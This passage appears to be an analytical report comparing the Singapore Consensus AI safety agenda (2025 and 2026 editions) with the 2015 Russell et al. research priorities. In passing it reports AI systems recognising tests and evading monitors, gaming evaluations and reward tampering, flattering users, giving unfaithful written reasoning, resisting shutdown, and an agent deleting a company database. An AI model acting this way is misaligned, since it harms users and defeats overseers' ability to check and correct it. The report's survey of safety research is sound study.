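If one cause defeats all three layers, the chance that they all fail stays close to one in ten. A system's ability to recognise when people are watching might be such a cause, because the system could behave well in tests and also evade monitoring. The value of several layers therefore depends on how differently they fail. Song and colleagues don't discuss this directly, but they propose research that combines several control strategies and estimates their joint probability of success.

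### What rivals might share

Companies and countries compete over AI, which gives them a reason to keep research secret. Song and colleagues argue that this reason is weaker for some safety research. They use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards, and they argue that AI incidents harm everyone.

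They take the idea from a 2025 paper by Bucknall and others on areas of technical AI safety where geopolitical rivals could cooperate. According to Song and colleagues, the candidate areas include certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

The agenda marks only a few entries as areas of mutual interest: thresholds for unacceptable risk, some tests for dangerous capabilities, shared records of serious incidents, and assessments of how well companies manage risk. All of these concern judging or monitoring AI systems. According to the introduction, there are examples in all three areas, but none are marked in the development section. One would expect the fewest examples there, because companies compete most directly over how to build their systems.

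The aviation comparison has limits. Song and colleagues point out that a method for drawing out dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share, because others could use it to make a system more dangerous. Companies may also have commercial reasons not to share. Bengio and colleagues write that concerns about reliability are a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. A company that learned how to make its agents much more reliable would have something valuable to sell, and a good reason to keep the method to itself.

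The 2026 edition changes the definition. Areas of mutual interest are now those where developers face "minimal downside risks" in collaborating. Let $b$ be what a company gains when its rivals also have a piece of safety knowledge, and $c$ what it loses by sharing it. The 2025 definition requires roughly

$$b > c,$$

while the 2026 definition requires only that $c$ be small. One of the new examples fits both. A shared filter for removing instructions for biological weapons from training data costs a company almost nothing to give away, because no developer benefits from having that text in its data.

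Bengio and colleagues add mechanisms built into computer chips, which could produce trustworthy statements about who is running what, where and in what quantity, without exposing confidential information. One country could use them to check that another is keeping an agreement, although the work of engineering them and integrating them into existing hardware is unfinished.

### Priorities or a catalogue

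The web page for Song and colleagues' document describes "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal of the meeting. The 2025 edition identifies areas much more thoroughly than it prioritises them. It has 13 numbered sections, many with several subsections, and a typical entry explains a problem, cites some work and ends with directions for future research. Song and colleagues don't rank the entries or estimate their cost, difficulty or likely benefit.

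*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials on the OECD's AI policy website, defends the Singapore Consensus as "not merely a list of ideas" but a response to concern that AI's capabilities are outpacing people's ability to evaluate and govern it. That concern explains why the officials wanted a list, but it doesn't help a funder decide where to start. The article also says that the three research areas deserve urgent attention, but together they cover testing, building and running AI systems, which leaves out very little technical work on safety.

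The agenda occasionally compares research areas. For example, Song and colleagues note that one survey found too little research on "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to see whether safety methods can detect it. But when two approaches compete, the agenda usually includes both. It proposes building systems with little or no autonomy and also ways to control highly autonomous ones, without advising how to split money between them.

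For these reasons the 2025 edition is better described as a catalogue with clear boundaries than as a set of priorities. Ranking the entries would have worked against the hosts' aim of displaying agreement. A funding agency can still compare the catalogue with its own grants and find, for example, that it funds nothing on secure testing infrastructure. Officials and scientists from different countries can also use it as a shared vocabulary.

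### The drafters' own research

Several people who wrote the agenda also wrote research that it recommends. One example is the "Scientist AI", which Bengio and others proposed in 2025. It would be a system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals, and it could act as a guardrail for a system that does. When an agent proposes an action $a$, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that $a$ violates any plausible interpretation of the safety rules. It would block the action if

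$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid a) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a limit that people set in advance, perhaps one in a thousand. Considering every plausible interpretation matters because an agent might otherwise pick a reading of the rules that happens to allow what it wants to do. The approach depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Song and colleagues write that certain versions could guarantee the identification of unsafe actions, with quantitative error bounds, and the only work they cite for this is Bengio's own paper.

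Another example comes from Tegmark's group at MIT, which studies "nested" scalable oversight. In this scheme a weak system that people trust supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n.$$

If supervising the strongest system directly worked half the time, and each of three smaller steps worked nine times in ten, the chain of three steps would work about 73 per cent of the time. That is better than direct supervision, but it would still fail in more than a quarter of cases. Song and colleagues cite this research twice, both times as promising. They attribute it to "an MIT group" without mentioning that Tegmark, who is one of them, is also a co-author of the research.

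The subsection on AI with guaranteed safety relies on a 2024 paper that Bengio, Russell and Tegmark wrote with others. Some of the source agendas also come from contributors to the Consensus. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and one of the other 13 documents is a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio, Song, Mindermann and others.

By a rough count, at least 17 of the 148 entries in the bibliography, or about one in nine, have a planning committee member or writing coordinator as an author. The count would be higher if it included the other contributors.

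The organisers may well have chosen these people because they are leading specialists, and an agenda that avoided their work would be worse. One in nine is not an alarming share for such a group, and the agenda also covers many approaches that none of the drafters invented. The count doesn't show whether the drafters treated their own ideas more favourably than other people's, but their wording gives some reason for concern. Song and colleagues say that debate between AI systems, an oversight method that other researchers proposed, might not work for superhuman systems, but they give no such warning about the Scientist AI.

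The 2026 revision is more cautious about its contributors' own work in some places and gives it more prominence in others. Bengio and colleagues removed the word "promising" from the passage on combining oversight methods and dropped the reference to the MIT group from the section on assessing loss of control. They now say only that "it is possible that" a Scientist AI could do the job. But Scientist AI is now the only example under its heading, whereas the 2025 edition also listed "AI control" methods developed by other researchers. A new guide for policymakers also includes non-agentic guardrails among its priorities. Outside reviewers with no stake in any of the approaches could have judged them more credibly, but neither edition mentions such a review of the research agenda.

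### The 2026 revision

Bengio and colleagues justify the second Exchange by the pace of the industry, writing that revenue from the most advanced models had grown by more than 400 per cent in a year and that investment in safety research needed to keep up. IMDA (2026) adds that countries must cooperate to make the best use of limited resources.

The process was much the same as in 2025, but the steering committee was larger and less academic. Its 14 members included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA. The process was harder to follow in 2026 because the new edition mentions "complementary recent research prioritisation frameworks" without naming them, whereas the 2025 edition lists the 13 documents it drew on.

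The most visible change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that are not prevented. In 2025 this was a single paragraph at the end of the control section. Bengio and colleagues say they made it a separate area because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough.

The argument is clearest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, so a dangerous ability that a company guards today could be freely available within a year. In the meantime, defenders can fix vulnerable software or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

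| Part of the agenda | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Seven sections, one of them on measurement science | Five sections, none on measurement science | None |
| Development | Open-weight models appear within a subsection on robustness; agents have no subsection of their own | Separate subsections on open-weight models, agents and interactions between agents | Open-weight models are catching up, and companies are deploying many more agents |
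| Control | "AGI and ASI control problem" | "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems" | None |
| Societal resilience | One paragraph under control | A fourth area with three sections | Incidents show that prevention has gaps |

Surprisingly, the 2026 edition drops the section on metrology, the science of measurement. The 2025 edition made better measurement one of three goals of risk assessment and called quantitative methods designed for AI an important open area. The section explained that tests often fail to measure real abilities, predict behaviour outside the laboratory, or capture abstract qualities such as deceptiveness. Some of this survives in the new section on system evaluations, which calls for better benchmarking methods and reproducible results. The discussion of insurance-style risk calculations, and of harms they cannot easily price, is gone. Bengio and colleagues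 may have merged the topics to save space, but they don't say so.

Bengio and colleagues don't explain the new title of the control section either. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. AGI and ASI both remain in the glossary, so they have not rejected the terms. But they also removed "such as AGI" from their description of loss of control, which suggests that they prefer plainer language. They may want people who doubt that AGI is near to still agree to study "highly capable" systems. They also removed the control section's entries on corrigibility and containment without explanation.

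The new area partly conflicts with the rule against policy research. Both editions say they cover only technical research, but the 2026 edition includes public education about AI, government preparation for terrorism, and the design of institutions to govern how AI agents interact. Its conclusion also takes a policy position by arguing that racing to develop powerful AI may be against everyone's interests.

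### Critical priorities and a policy guide

Bengio and colleagues go further than the 2025 edition in setting priorities. They call three critical: dealing with the growing misuse of AI, making open-weight models safer, and developing tests and controls that still work when AI systems try to evade them. They chose these because they think each has become more pressing over the past year. For example, systems can now often tell when they are being tested, and companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI.

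The 2026 revision gives the agenda a criterion it lacked in 2025 for choosing problems. The criterion favours problems that have recently become visibly worse over those that are just as serious as they were in 2025. Mathematical verification of AI systems, which the agenda describes as currently impractical for the most advanced models, is not among the critical priorities, although such slow research may need to start early.

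The three priorities are also broad. The one on misuse refers readers to the entire sections on development, control and resilience. Bengio and colleagues admit in their conclusion that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research. They still report a high level of agreement on priorities, which probably means agreement on what belongs on the list.

A separate guide sorts the research by policy area: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. For each area, it explains what is at stake and lists the research that experts consider most urgent. On child safety, Bengio and colleagues write that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A government that followed this advice would spend less on new research and more on enforcement.

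The guide also gives a rough indication of what the drafters emphasise. Six of its seven policy areas refer readers to the main report's section on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem. None refers to the subsections on truthfulness, quantitative verification, or understanding how models work internally. A guide for officials naturally favours research with a direct use, so these omissions don't show that the contributors consider the topics unimportant. But an official who read only the guide would not learn that the agenda includes work on models' inner workings.

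Finally, 21 topics in the main report now begin with short notes headed "Updates", "Advantages" and "Challenges". This format requires the writers to give a weakness for every approach. Under scalable oversight, for example, the "Challenges" note covers the risk behind the warning about safetywashing. The 2025 edition also discussed weaknesses, but not for every entry or in a consistent place. The notes don't score the approaches, so readers still have to decide whether a weakness is serious enough to rule out an approach.

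### Ten principles for managing agents

Unlike the main report, the companion report describes how organisations can manage the risks of AI agents with existing or emerging methods. Bengio and colleagues added it because companies were deploying agents quickly while the rules for managing them were still being developed. Its ten principles follow an agent from design to operation, and each addresses a particular danger.

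| Stage | Principle | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | An agent acquires powers that its task does not require |
| | Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or on whose authority |
| | Auditability | Nobody has a record of what the agent did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | An organisation releases an agent without knowing how it might fail |
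| | Adversarial resilience | Attackers exploit the agent's tools, its suppliers or other agents |
| | Multi-agent stability | Errors spread and grow as agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | The agent drifts away from authorised behaviour unnoticed |
| | Interruptibility | Nobody can stop or reverse a harmful action |
| | Legibility | People cannot follow the agent's reasoning |
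| | Human oversight | The agent takes high-stakes actions without meaningful human review |

Least privilege shows how the principles work in practice. In traditional computer security, an administrator gives a program the fewest permissions it needs and then does not change them. An agent's needs change as it works, so its permissions should too. An agent booking a trip might need to read a calendar at first and make one payment later, and it should never need to delete email. If it tries to do something outside its current task, a person should have to approve the action.

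Permissions alone are not enough because an attacker may take over the agent, so Bengio and colleagues also recommend isolating it from the rest of the computer. They cite Anthropic's argument that isolation must limit both file and network access, since a compromised agent could use either one to get around limits on the other. OpenAI's coding agents run with network access off by default and can edit files only in the active workspace.

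Bengio and colleagues looked for principles that several companies had put into practice or several governments had recommended independently. For least privilege, they found support from agencies in Singapore, the United States and China, and from companies including Google, Alibaba and Huawei. Such agreement among rivals is good evidence that a principle is acceptable and practical, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm, because organisations can copy one another or share a mistaken assumption.

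The main report describes a July 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent wiped a software company's database. The agent could not have done this without permission to delete the data. For cases where prevention fails, the interruptibility principle calls for a means of reversing consequential actions. It also requires that the mechanism for stopping an agent be outside the agent's control, so that it works even if the agent resists. Corrigibility is a separate property that concerns whether the agent would resist at all.

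Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that the principles differ in maturity. Tools for some are available and work together, but managing groups of interacting agents is still a research problem. Responsibility is also divided. A developer can build permission checks into an agent, but the organisation deploying it can grant excessive access, and a cloud provider has to supply the isolated environment it runs in.

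## Which problems the agendas share, and which were dropped or added

Russell and colleagues sorted their computer-science problems under verification, validity, security and control, and all four have counterparts in the Singapore agenda. Most of their material on economics, law and weapons has no counterpart there. The table tracks 21 problems through the 2015 article, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) and the 2026 edition. Its groups are approximate, since some problems changed so much that they could count as either old or new.

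| Problem | 2015 article | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carried over* | | | |
| Verification | Short-term and long-term sections | Section under development, plus a subsection on guaranteed safety | Section under development, with safety by design folded in |
| Specification and validity | Short-term and long-term sections | Section under development | Shorter section under development |
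| Security | Short-term and long-term sections | Robustness to attack; agent authentication | Adversarial robustness; AI for cyber defence |
| Control | Short-term and long-term sections | One of three main areas | One of four main areas, without entries on off-switches or overrides |
| Corrigibility | Long-term control | Entry under control | No entry; tests of shutdown resistance under risk assessment |
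| Containment | Long-term security | Entry under control | Sandboxing of agents, under development |
| Value learning | Long-term validity | "Assistance games", under specification | The same, with a new doubt |
| Foundations of agent reasoning | Long-term validity | Part of the entry on corrigibility | No entry |
| Self-improving systems | Long-term verification and control | Part of the entry on corrigibility | Measuring the automation of AI research, under resilience |
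| *Dropped or reduced* | | | |
| Jobs and the economy | Four entries | Field tests | Field tests and usage studies |
| Liability law | Entry on law | Logs that could help settle responsibility | Identity systems for agents |
| Autonomous weapons | Entry on law, and an example under control | None | One sentence on drones |
| Self-driving cars | Main example | Illustrations | Out of scope, but still illustrations |
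| Privacy | Entry on law | A topic for field tests and a constraint on monitoring | The same |
| *Added* | | | |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | A passing mention of test-beds | Section under risk assessment | Part of the section on system evaluations |
| Interpretability | None | Subsection under verification | Subsection under verification |
| Honesty of written reasoning | None | Entry under interpretability | Entry under control |
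| Open-weight models | None | Part of robustness | Own subsection |
| Deliberately flawed test models | None | Own subsection | None |
| Tracing of content and models | None | Entries under control | Entries under resilience |
| Hardware that reports or limits what chips run | None | Entries under control | Entries under control and resilience |

### Shared wording

Both Singapore glossaries repeat, word for word, the two "did I build" questions that Russell and colleagues use to explain verification and validity. The glossaries leave out the 2015 article's question about control, which was whether the builder of a faulty system can still fix it.

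All three documents also quote the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who warned in 1994 that the public would not accept autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Each time, the quotation introduces a list of engineering tasks. It follows a mention of autonomous vehicles, trading systems and weapons in the 2015 article, and opens the discussion of how to develop general-purpose AI in the Singapore editions.

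The two questions are weak evidence that one agenda drew on the other, because they are standard in software engineering. The quotation is better evidence, since few writers would independently pick the same sentence from a 1994 technical report and use it in the same way. Russell and Tegmark, who worked on both agendas, probably brought it to the Singapore Consensus. But the Singapore drafters don't seem to have copied the passage from the 2015 article, because their bibliography cites a 2009 reprint of the report and the 2015 article cites the original.

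That bibliography also lists a 2017 survey of safety research that Richard Mallah prepared for a later Future of Life Institute conference. Mallah helped draft the 2015 article and took part in the 2025 Exchange.

### Problems that carried over

The Singapore Consensus includes corrigibility, containment, value learning and the foundations of agent reasoning. All four come from the long-term half of the 2015 article, which was about systems with broad abilities that nobody had built. Much of the short-term half is missing from the Singapore Consensus, which makes sense because the newer agenda focuses on general-purpose systems.

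Value learning has the clearest line of descent. The 2015 article proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches a person and infers what they want. Song and colleagues instead propose "assistance games", citing a 2016 paper on "cooperative" inverse reinforcement learning that Russell co-wrote. The system in an assistance game knows that it is uncertain about the person's goal and tries to help anyway. Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants tea and a 40 per cent chance that she wants coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth nothing, and interrupting her to ask costs 0.1. Then

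$$\text{value of making tea now} = 0.6, \qquad \text{value of asking first} = 1 - 0.1 = 0.9,$$

so the robot should ask. The 2026 edition keeps assistance games but adds a difficulty: people's preferences may be incomplete, or may change with the way someone asks about them. If the owner has not decided what she wants, the robot has no settled goal to discover.

Corrigibility changed from a design problem into something to measure. Russell and colleagues wanted utility functions or decision procedures that would give a system no reason to avoid shutdown. Song and colleagues kept that aim and also asked to what extent self-improving systems will keep their goals. The 2026 edition has no entry on corrigibility, but its section on loss of control cites experiments that test whether AI systems resist shutdown. These tests are valuable, and there was little to test in 2015, but they can only show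 that a system resists. Developers would still need a method for building one that doesn't.

In 2015, containment was a fallback for a very capable system whose goals had turned out badly. In the 2026 edition, a sandbox limits the damage from an agent that makes a mistake, follows a fraudster's hidden instructions, or tries to escape. Developers already use sandboxes, so this work has a much more immediate use than it did in 2015.

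Of the 2015 priorities, the theoretical work on reasoning carried over least. Neither Singapore edition mentions logical uncertainty or the obstacle from Löb's theorem. The first edition mentions research on how "idealised" agents would reason about morality and about one another, but the 2026 edition drops it. The closest remaining topic is the 2026 subsection on trustworthy interaction between agents, which covers cooperation, conflict and collusion among agents that serve different users. One likely reason for dropping the theoretical work is that modern systems do not decide what to do by proving theorems, so a limit on what they could prove about their successors has no obvious effect on them.

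Both agendas include security, but the typical attack has changed. Russell and colleagues were thinking of bugs such as Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory. A verified program would not have such a flaw. But attackers can "jailbreak" a language model by writing to it in a way that gets around its training, even if every line of the surrounding code is correct. Verified software therefore protects against much less of the security problem than it did in 2015.

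Some of the older security ideas have come back. In 2015, Russell and colleagues suggested using machine learning to find exploitable flaws in programs, and reputation systems to help networked AI systems decide which others to trust. The 2026 edition recommends AI tools that find and patch vulnerabilities, and reputation systems for agents on the web. The 2015 article also argued that, from a cryptographic perspective, long-term progress seemed to favour defenders. The 2026 edition expresses less confidence in this and says research has to shift the balance between attack and defence.

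The 2015 article also discussed an intelligence explosion under long-term control. The 2025 edition doesn't use the term, although it mentions self-improving systems and lists AI research among the abilities that could help a system undermine human control. The 2026 edition returns to the topic, with questions about how plausible and how imminent an "unmanageable" intelligence explosion is. Because companies now use AI throughout their own research, it can also propose concrete measurements, such as how companies divide research effort between people and AI, and whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated work on capabilities.

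### Problems that dropped out

Both agendas call for research on AI's economic effects, but only the 2015 article also calls for research on how governments should respond. Russell and colleagues wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, and studies of policies such as apprenticeships, tax reform and a basic income. In the Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues recommend field tests of AI's effects on labour, inequality and market concentration, and cite data that Anthropic published on which professions use its systems.

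On liability, the 2015 article discussed whether courts should treat AI under existing internet and software law or separately, and mentioned a proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission in the United States. The Singapore Consensus drops both topics but keeps research on producing the evidence a court would need, such as logs of an agent's actions. Song and colleagues also add the question of how developers can ensure that autonomous systems learn to follow the law, whereas the 2015 article was mainly concerned with who should pay when a machine causes harm.

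The entry on autonomous weapons was the longest in the 2015 article's list of legal and ethical problems. Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus has an entry on them. A sentence in the 2026 edition proposes simulations to find out whether general-purpose vision models could help many people misuse autonomous drones. That edition also cites a 2019 paper, *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, as a source on accountability for AI agents in general.

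The phrase "meaningful human control" has also come to be used more broadly. Russell and colleagues used it mainly for weapons and vehicles. Song and colleagues want a numerical measure of how much meaningful control operators have over any AI system, and the 2026 edition applies the phrase to institutions that might gradually hand their decisions to AI.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus explicitly excludes self-driving cars from its scope but still uses them as an example. Both editions note that a car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. The example illustrates what can go wrong when several AI systems interact, and neither edition uses it to propose research on cars.

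The 2015 article treats privacy as a right that AI might threaten by interpreting data from cameras, phone lines and email. The Singapore Consensus still lists privacy among the effects to study, but it also recommends that companies monitor their users for signs of misuse, which makes protecting privacy one of the obstacles to safety research.

### Problems that the Singapore editions added

The 2015 article does not discuss interpretability, although the Future of Life Institute's longer survey from the time proposed studying how to read a system's beliefs and goals from the outside. The Singapore Consensus calls for methods to find the parts of a model that represent concepts such as deception, and to trace a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. The 2026 edition adds that it is unclear how much these methods improve on simpler ones.

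A related problem is that many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may not show their real reasons. Overseers could otherwise read it for signs of trouble. Song and colleagues describe an experiment in which models picked an answer because of a hint, such as the correct answer always being "B", and then presented a logical argument as their reason. Training against suspicious reasoning can also backfire, as it did with the system that wrote "let's hack". The 2025 edition treats this as a question about understanding models, while the 2026 edition moves it to the control section, where the written reasoning is something to monitor while the system runs.

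The 2015 article only loosely anticipates tests of dangerous capabilities, in its mention of "reliable and secure test-beds for AI systems at a variety of capability levels". The Singapore agenda adds a distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. A model might be able to plan a cyberattack but almost never agree to help with one. Researchers need to measure both to estimate the risk, and a user who removes the model's safeguards changes its tendencies but not its capabilities.

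Open-weight models need separate treatment. According to Song and colleagues, a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo the protections developers build into them. The company that released the model cannot then withdraw it or see how people are using it.

Tracing covers both AI-generated content and the models themselves. One method for text is a watermark, a statistical bias that a reader would not notice. Suppose a developer secretly marks half of all words as favoured, with the choice changing from one position to the next, and makes its model prefer them. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of

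$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 7.$$

A text with 150 favoured words is about seven standard deviations above the average, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. Rewriting the text can weaken the signal. Song and colleagues compare this to fingerprints, which criminals can avoid leaving but which are still useful to the police.

The only hardware research the 2015 article covers is on designs that prevent exploitable bugs. The Singapore agenda calls for chips that can report who is running what, and its 2025 edition also discusses chips that could block unauthorised work. The 2026 edition omits the passage on blocking and concentrates on reporting, which companies and governments may find easier to accept.

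The 2026 edition omits three subsections added in 2025. They covered models with deliberate flaws, making precise edits to a model, and stopping rivals from copying a model by training another on its answers.

### Verification: from designed parts to trained networks

Russell and colleagues' plan for verification assumes that engineers have designed the machine's parts. One module might predict what will happen, another might score the possible outcomes, and another might choose an action. Engineers could prove something about each module and then combine the proofs. Suppose a car's sensor module estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead to within a metre ($\chi$) whenever the weather is clear ($\phi$). Suppose its braking module prevents a collision ($\psi$) whenever the estimate is that accurate. Then

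$$(\phi \rightarrow \chi) \ \text{and} \ (\chi \rightarrow \psi) \ \text{together imply} \ \phi \rightarrow \psi.$$

The method depends on $\chi$, a precise statement of what one part guarantees to the next. A large language model has no comparable parts, because training sets its parameters and no engineer designed a module for, say, recognising a dangerous request. Russell and colleagues knew that learning made proofs harder and cited some early work on verifying neural networks, but they gave more space to systems built from modules.

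Song and colleagues mostly apply formal proof to things around the network, such as code written by an AI system or the software that contains it. They also describe extracting an algorithm that a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which engineers could then verify. They acknowledge that this approach is limited, because a physicist could write a program for steering a rocket but not for how she recognises her mother. The old idea of combining verified components remains as one item in a short list.

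Verifying the network itself now means gathering evidence. Testers attack a model through its prompts or programming interface, or by altering its parameters, and other researchers study its internal workings. A developer can then combine the results in a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low.

This evidence is much weaker than a proof. One successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a model never gives instructions for making a bomb, but no number of failed attacks can establish it. Suppose testers sample $n$ conversations at random and find no failures. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

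$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. Such tests give less assurance against attackers, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. The 2026 edition cites a competition in which people found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

The 2026 edition also sets a more modest goal for mathematical methods. In 2025 the aim was high-confidence assurance that a system meets its specification, and Song and colleagues wrote that formal verification gives a "100% guarantee" if its assumptions hold. The 2026 edition drops that remark and instead discusses bounds on how likely certain behaviours are. Verification now also includes checking that a system is what its developer claims it to be. This is partly a question of whether a company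 is telling the truth, and it has no equivalent in the 2015 article.

### Validity: from dumped dirt to flattery

The maker can fix the vacuum cleaner's badly written goal by rewarding a clean floor, which is easy to define and measure. Russell and colleagues expected "very capable and general" systems to pose a harder version of the problem by tampering with their reward signals.

Song and colleagues report early examples of such tampering in existing language models. They also describe a more common failure, in which developers train a chatbot to give answers that users approve of and it learns to pander to their opinions. A simple model shows the resemblance to the vacuum cleaner. Let a user's approval be

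$$A = H + G,$$

where $H$ is the approval that an answer earns by being helpful and $G$ is what it earns by being flattering. Suppose an honest answer to someone with a mistaken belief scores $H = 5$ and $G = 0$, while a flattering answer scores $H = 2$ and $G = 5$. Training on approval favours the flattering answer by 7 to 5. The maker of the vacuum cleaner could switch to measuring the floor, but the chatbot's developer sees only $A$. Separating the two parts would require raters who reliably know when someone is flattering them.

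The Singapore Consensus suggests testing a specification by searching for behaviour that would score well under it but that people would hate. It also warns that a user can break a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, so a rule that judges one request at a time will miss the purpose. Where people disagree and no single specification could satisfy everyone, it suggests borrowing methods from voting.

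The 2026 edition's examples include flattering chatbots linked to psychosis, mental health crises and suicide. It also says that OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly failed to catch excessive flattery in its GPT-4o model, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Systems now also exploit loopholes in the tests, scoring well on an evaluation without doing what it was meant to measure.

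Developers have responded partly by writing goals down again. Some now publish long "specifications" or "constitutions" that describe how their models should behave. These are written in ordinary language, unlike the formal $\psi$ of a verification theorem. Like the laws that Russell and colleagues discussed, they rely on shared background values, and the model must have learned those values.

### How much is technology, and how much is scope?

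The scope rules explain nearly all of the removals between 2015 and 2025; changes in technology did not make liability or labour policy less important. The Singapore Consensus kept measurement and record-keeping, which count as technical research, but left out the policy questions about the same jobs and accidents. Cars and weapons mostly disappeared because the agenda covers only general-purpose AI.

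Changes in technology explain most of the additions. Nobody could study whether a chatbot's written reasoning was honest until chatbots wrote out their reasoning. In 2015, open-weight models and AI-generated images were not yet the practical problems they later became. The Singapore Consensus's restriction to general-purpose AI also depends on the technology. In 2015, that restriction would have removed most of the short-term half of the article and left an agenda mainly about machines that didn't exist.

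If the Singapore Consensus had used the 2015 article's broader scope, it would probably have kept most of its new problems and added sections on labour policy, liability and weapons. If its scope had been narrower but AI technology had not changed since 2015, it would probably have looked much like the article's long-term half.

Some changes fit neither explanation. Interpretability could have been in the 2015 article, since people close to the article were already proposing such work. The removals between the 2025 and 2026 editions are also hard to explain by scope, because the scope rules hardly changed. Corrigibility, off-switches and deliberately flawed test models are all technical topics that apply to general-purpose AI, and the 2026 edition reports growing evidence of systems undermining control. These removals were most likely editorial. The companion report on agents covers ways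 of stopping agents, and the drafters may have wanted to make room for open-weight models and societal resilience.

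## Which disciplines shaped each agenda

Most of the problems that dropped out between 2015 and 2025 belonged to economics or law, which suggests that the two agendas also drew on different disciplines. The relevant evidence is the fields the writers say they need, the fields of the contributors, and the fields of the works cited. These can differ, since writers can call for political scientists and then cite none, and an economist can comment on a draft without influencing it.

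### Who brought which field to the 2015 article

Russell and colleagues call their research "by necessity interdisciplinary" because it involves both society and AI. They list economics, law, philosophy, computer security, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as intended) and the branches of AI. In their view, AI researchers had until then mostly worked on techniques that are neutral about purpose, so asking how to make AI beneficial expanded the field.

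Russell and colleagues make more specific requests for expertise in individual sections. The economic questions span fields from economics to psychology, and the legal and ethical ones need computer scientists, lawyers, political scientists and ethicists. The citations don't always follow these requests. On the link between unemployment and unhappiness, which sounds like a matter for psychologists, they cite two papers from *The Economic Journal*.

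The 2015 priorities article doesn't list the fields of the 18 reviewers it thanks, but it cites works by nine of them, which give a fair idea of each one's expertise.

| Reviewer | Subject of the cited work | Where the article uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Automation, wealth and inequality | Jobs, and policies for people who lose them |
| Michael Osborne | Which occupations machines could take over | Labour market forecasts |
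| James Manyika | Economic effects of new technologies and big data | Disruption of markets; privacy |
| Ryan Calo | Law for robots and AI | Liability and the law on autonomous vehicles |
| Heather Roff | Ethics of war | Human control over weapons |
| Eric Horvitz | Reasoning with limited computing time; AI's long-term effects | Long-term validity and control |
| Bart Selman | The 2009 AAAI panel | Professional ethics; the intelligence explosion |
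| Murray Shanahan | The "technological singularity" | Economic impact; long-term control |
| Bill Hibbard | Avoiding unintended behaviour in AI | Long-term control |

In economics and law, the reviewers had written on the very questions in the article. The article also covers computer security and formal methods at length, but it cites no work on either field by anyone in the table. Those fields probably came in through the literature, or through the other nine reviewers, whose work Russell and colleagues don't cite. The acknowledgments don't show what each reviewer changed. Calo may have suggested the question about a robotics commission, or Russell and colleagues may have taken it from his paper and then asked him to check it.

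### What the two agendas cite

Neither agenda includes figures on the disciplines it cites. The counts below were made for this report and are rough, because they come from a single pass over each reference list that no second coder checked.

Each cited work is assigned to one field, based on its title and place of publication, not its author's job. If these suggest two fields, or if the reference list gives no title, the choice is based on the passage that cites the work. AI, the rest of computer science, engineering, logic and decision theory form one group, because separating them would mean guessing about dozens of papers. The 2015 article cites 88 works, 85 as numbered references and three only by name in the text. The Singapore Consensus has 148 bibliography entries, or 142 without repeats.

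| Field of the cited work | 2015 article | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, AI and engineering | 58 (66%) | 115 (81%) |
| Economics and business | 12 (14%) | 1 (1%) |
| Law and policy | 8 (9%) | 16 (11%) |
| Philosophy and ethics | 7 (8%) | 4 (3%) |
| Other social science | 0 | 5 (4%) |
| Journalism and physics | 3 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

(Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

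Economics, law, policy, philosophy and other social science make up 31 per cent of the works cited in 2015 (27 works) and 18 per cent of those cited in 2025 (26 works). Their share fell because the second agenda cites many more works from computing.

The share for law and policy rose slightly even though the Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, partly because companies and governments had produced rules for AI by 2025. Five of the 16 works are such rules: the European Union's AI Act, the American guidelines on misuse, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Song and colleagues cite the Act and the companies' frameworks as the setting in which risk assessment takes place, and the American guidelines as a source of research problems. Russell and colleagues cite legal scholarship, including articles from the *Washington Law Review* and the *American Journal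 of International Law*, because they wanted lawyers to work on the questions.

Economics changed most, from 12 cited works in the 2015 article to one in the Singapore Consensus. That one is Anthropic's Economic Index, which the company compiles about the use of its own product.

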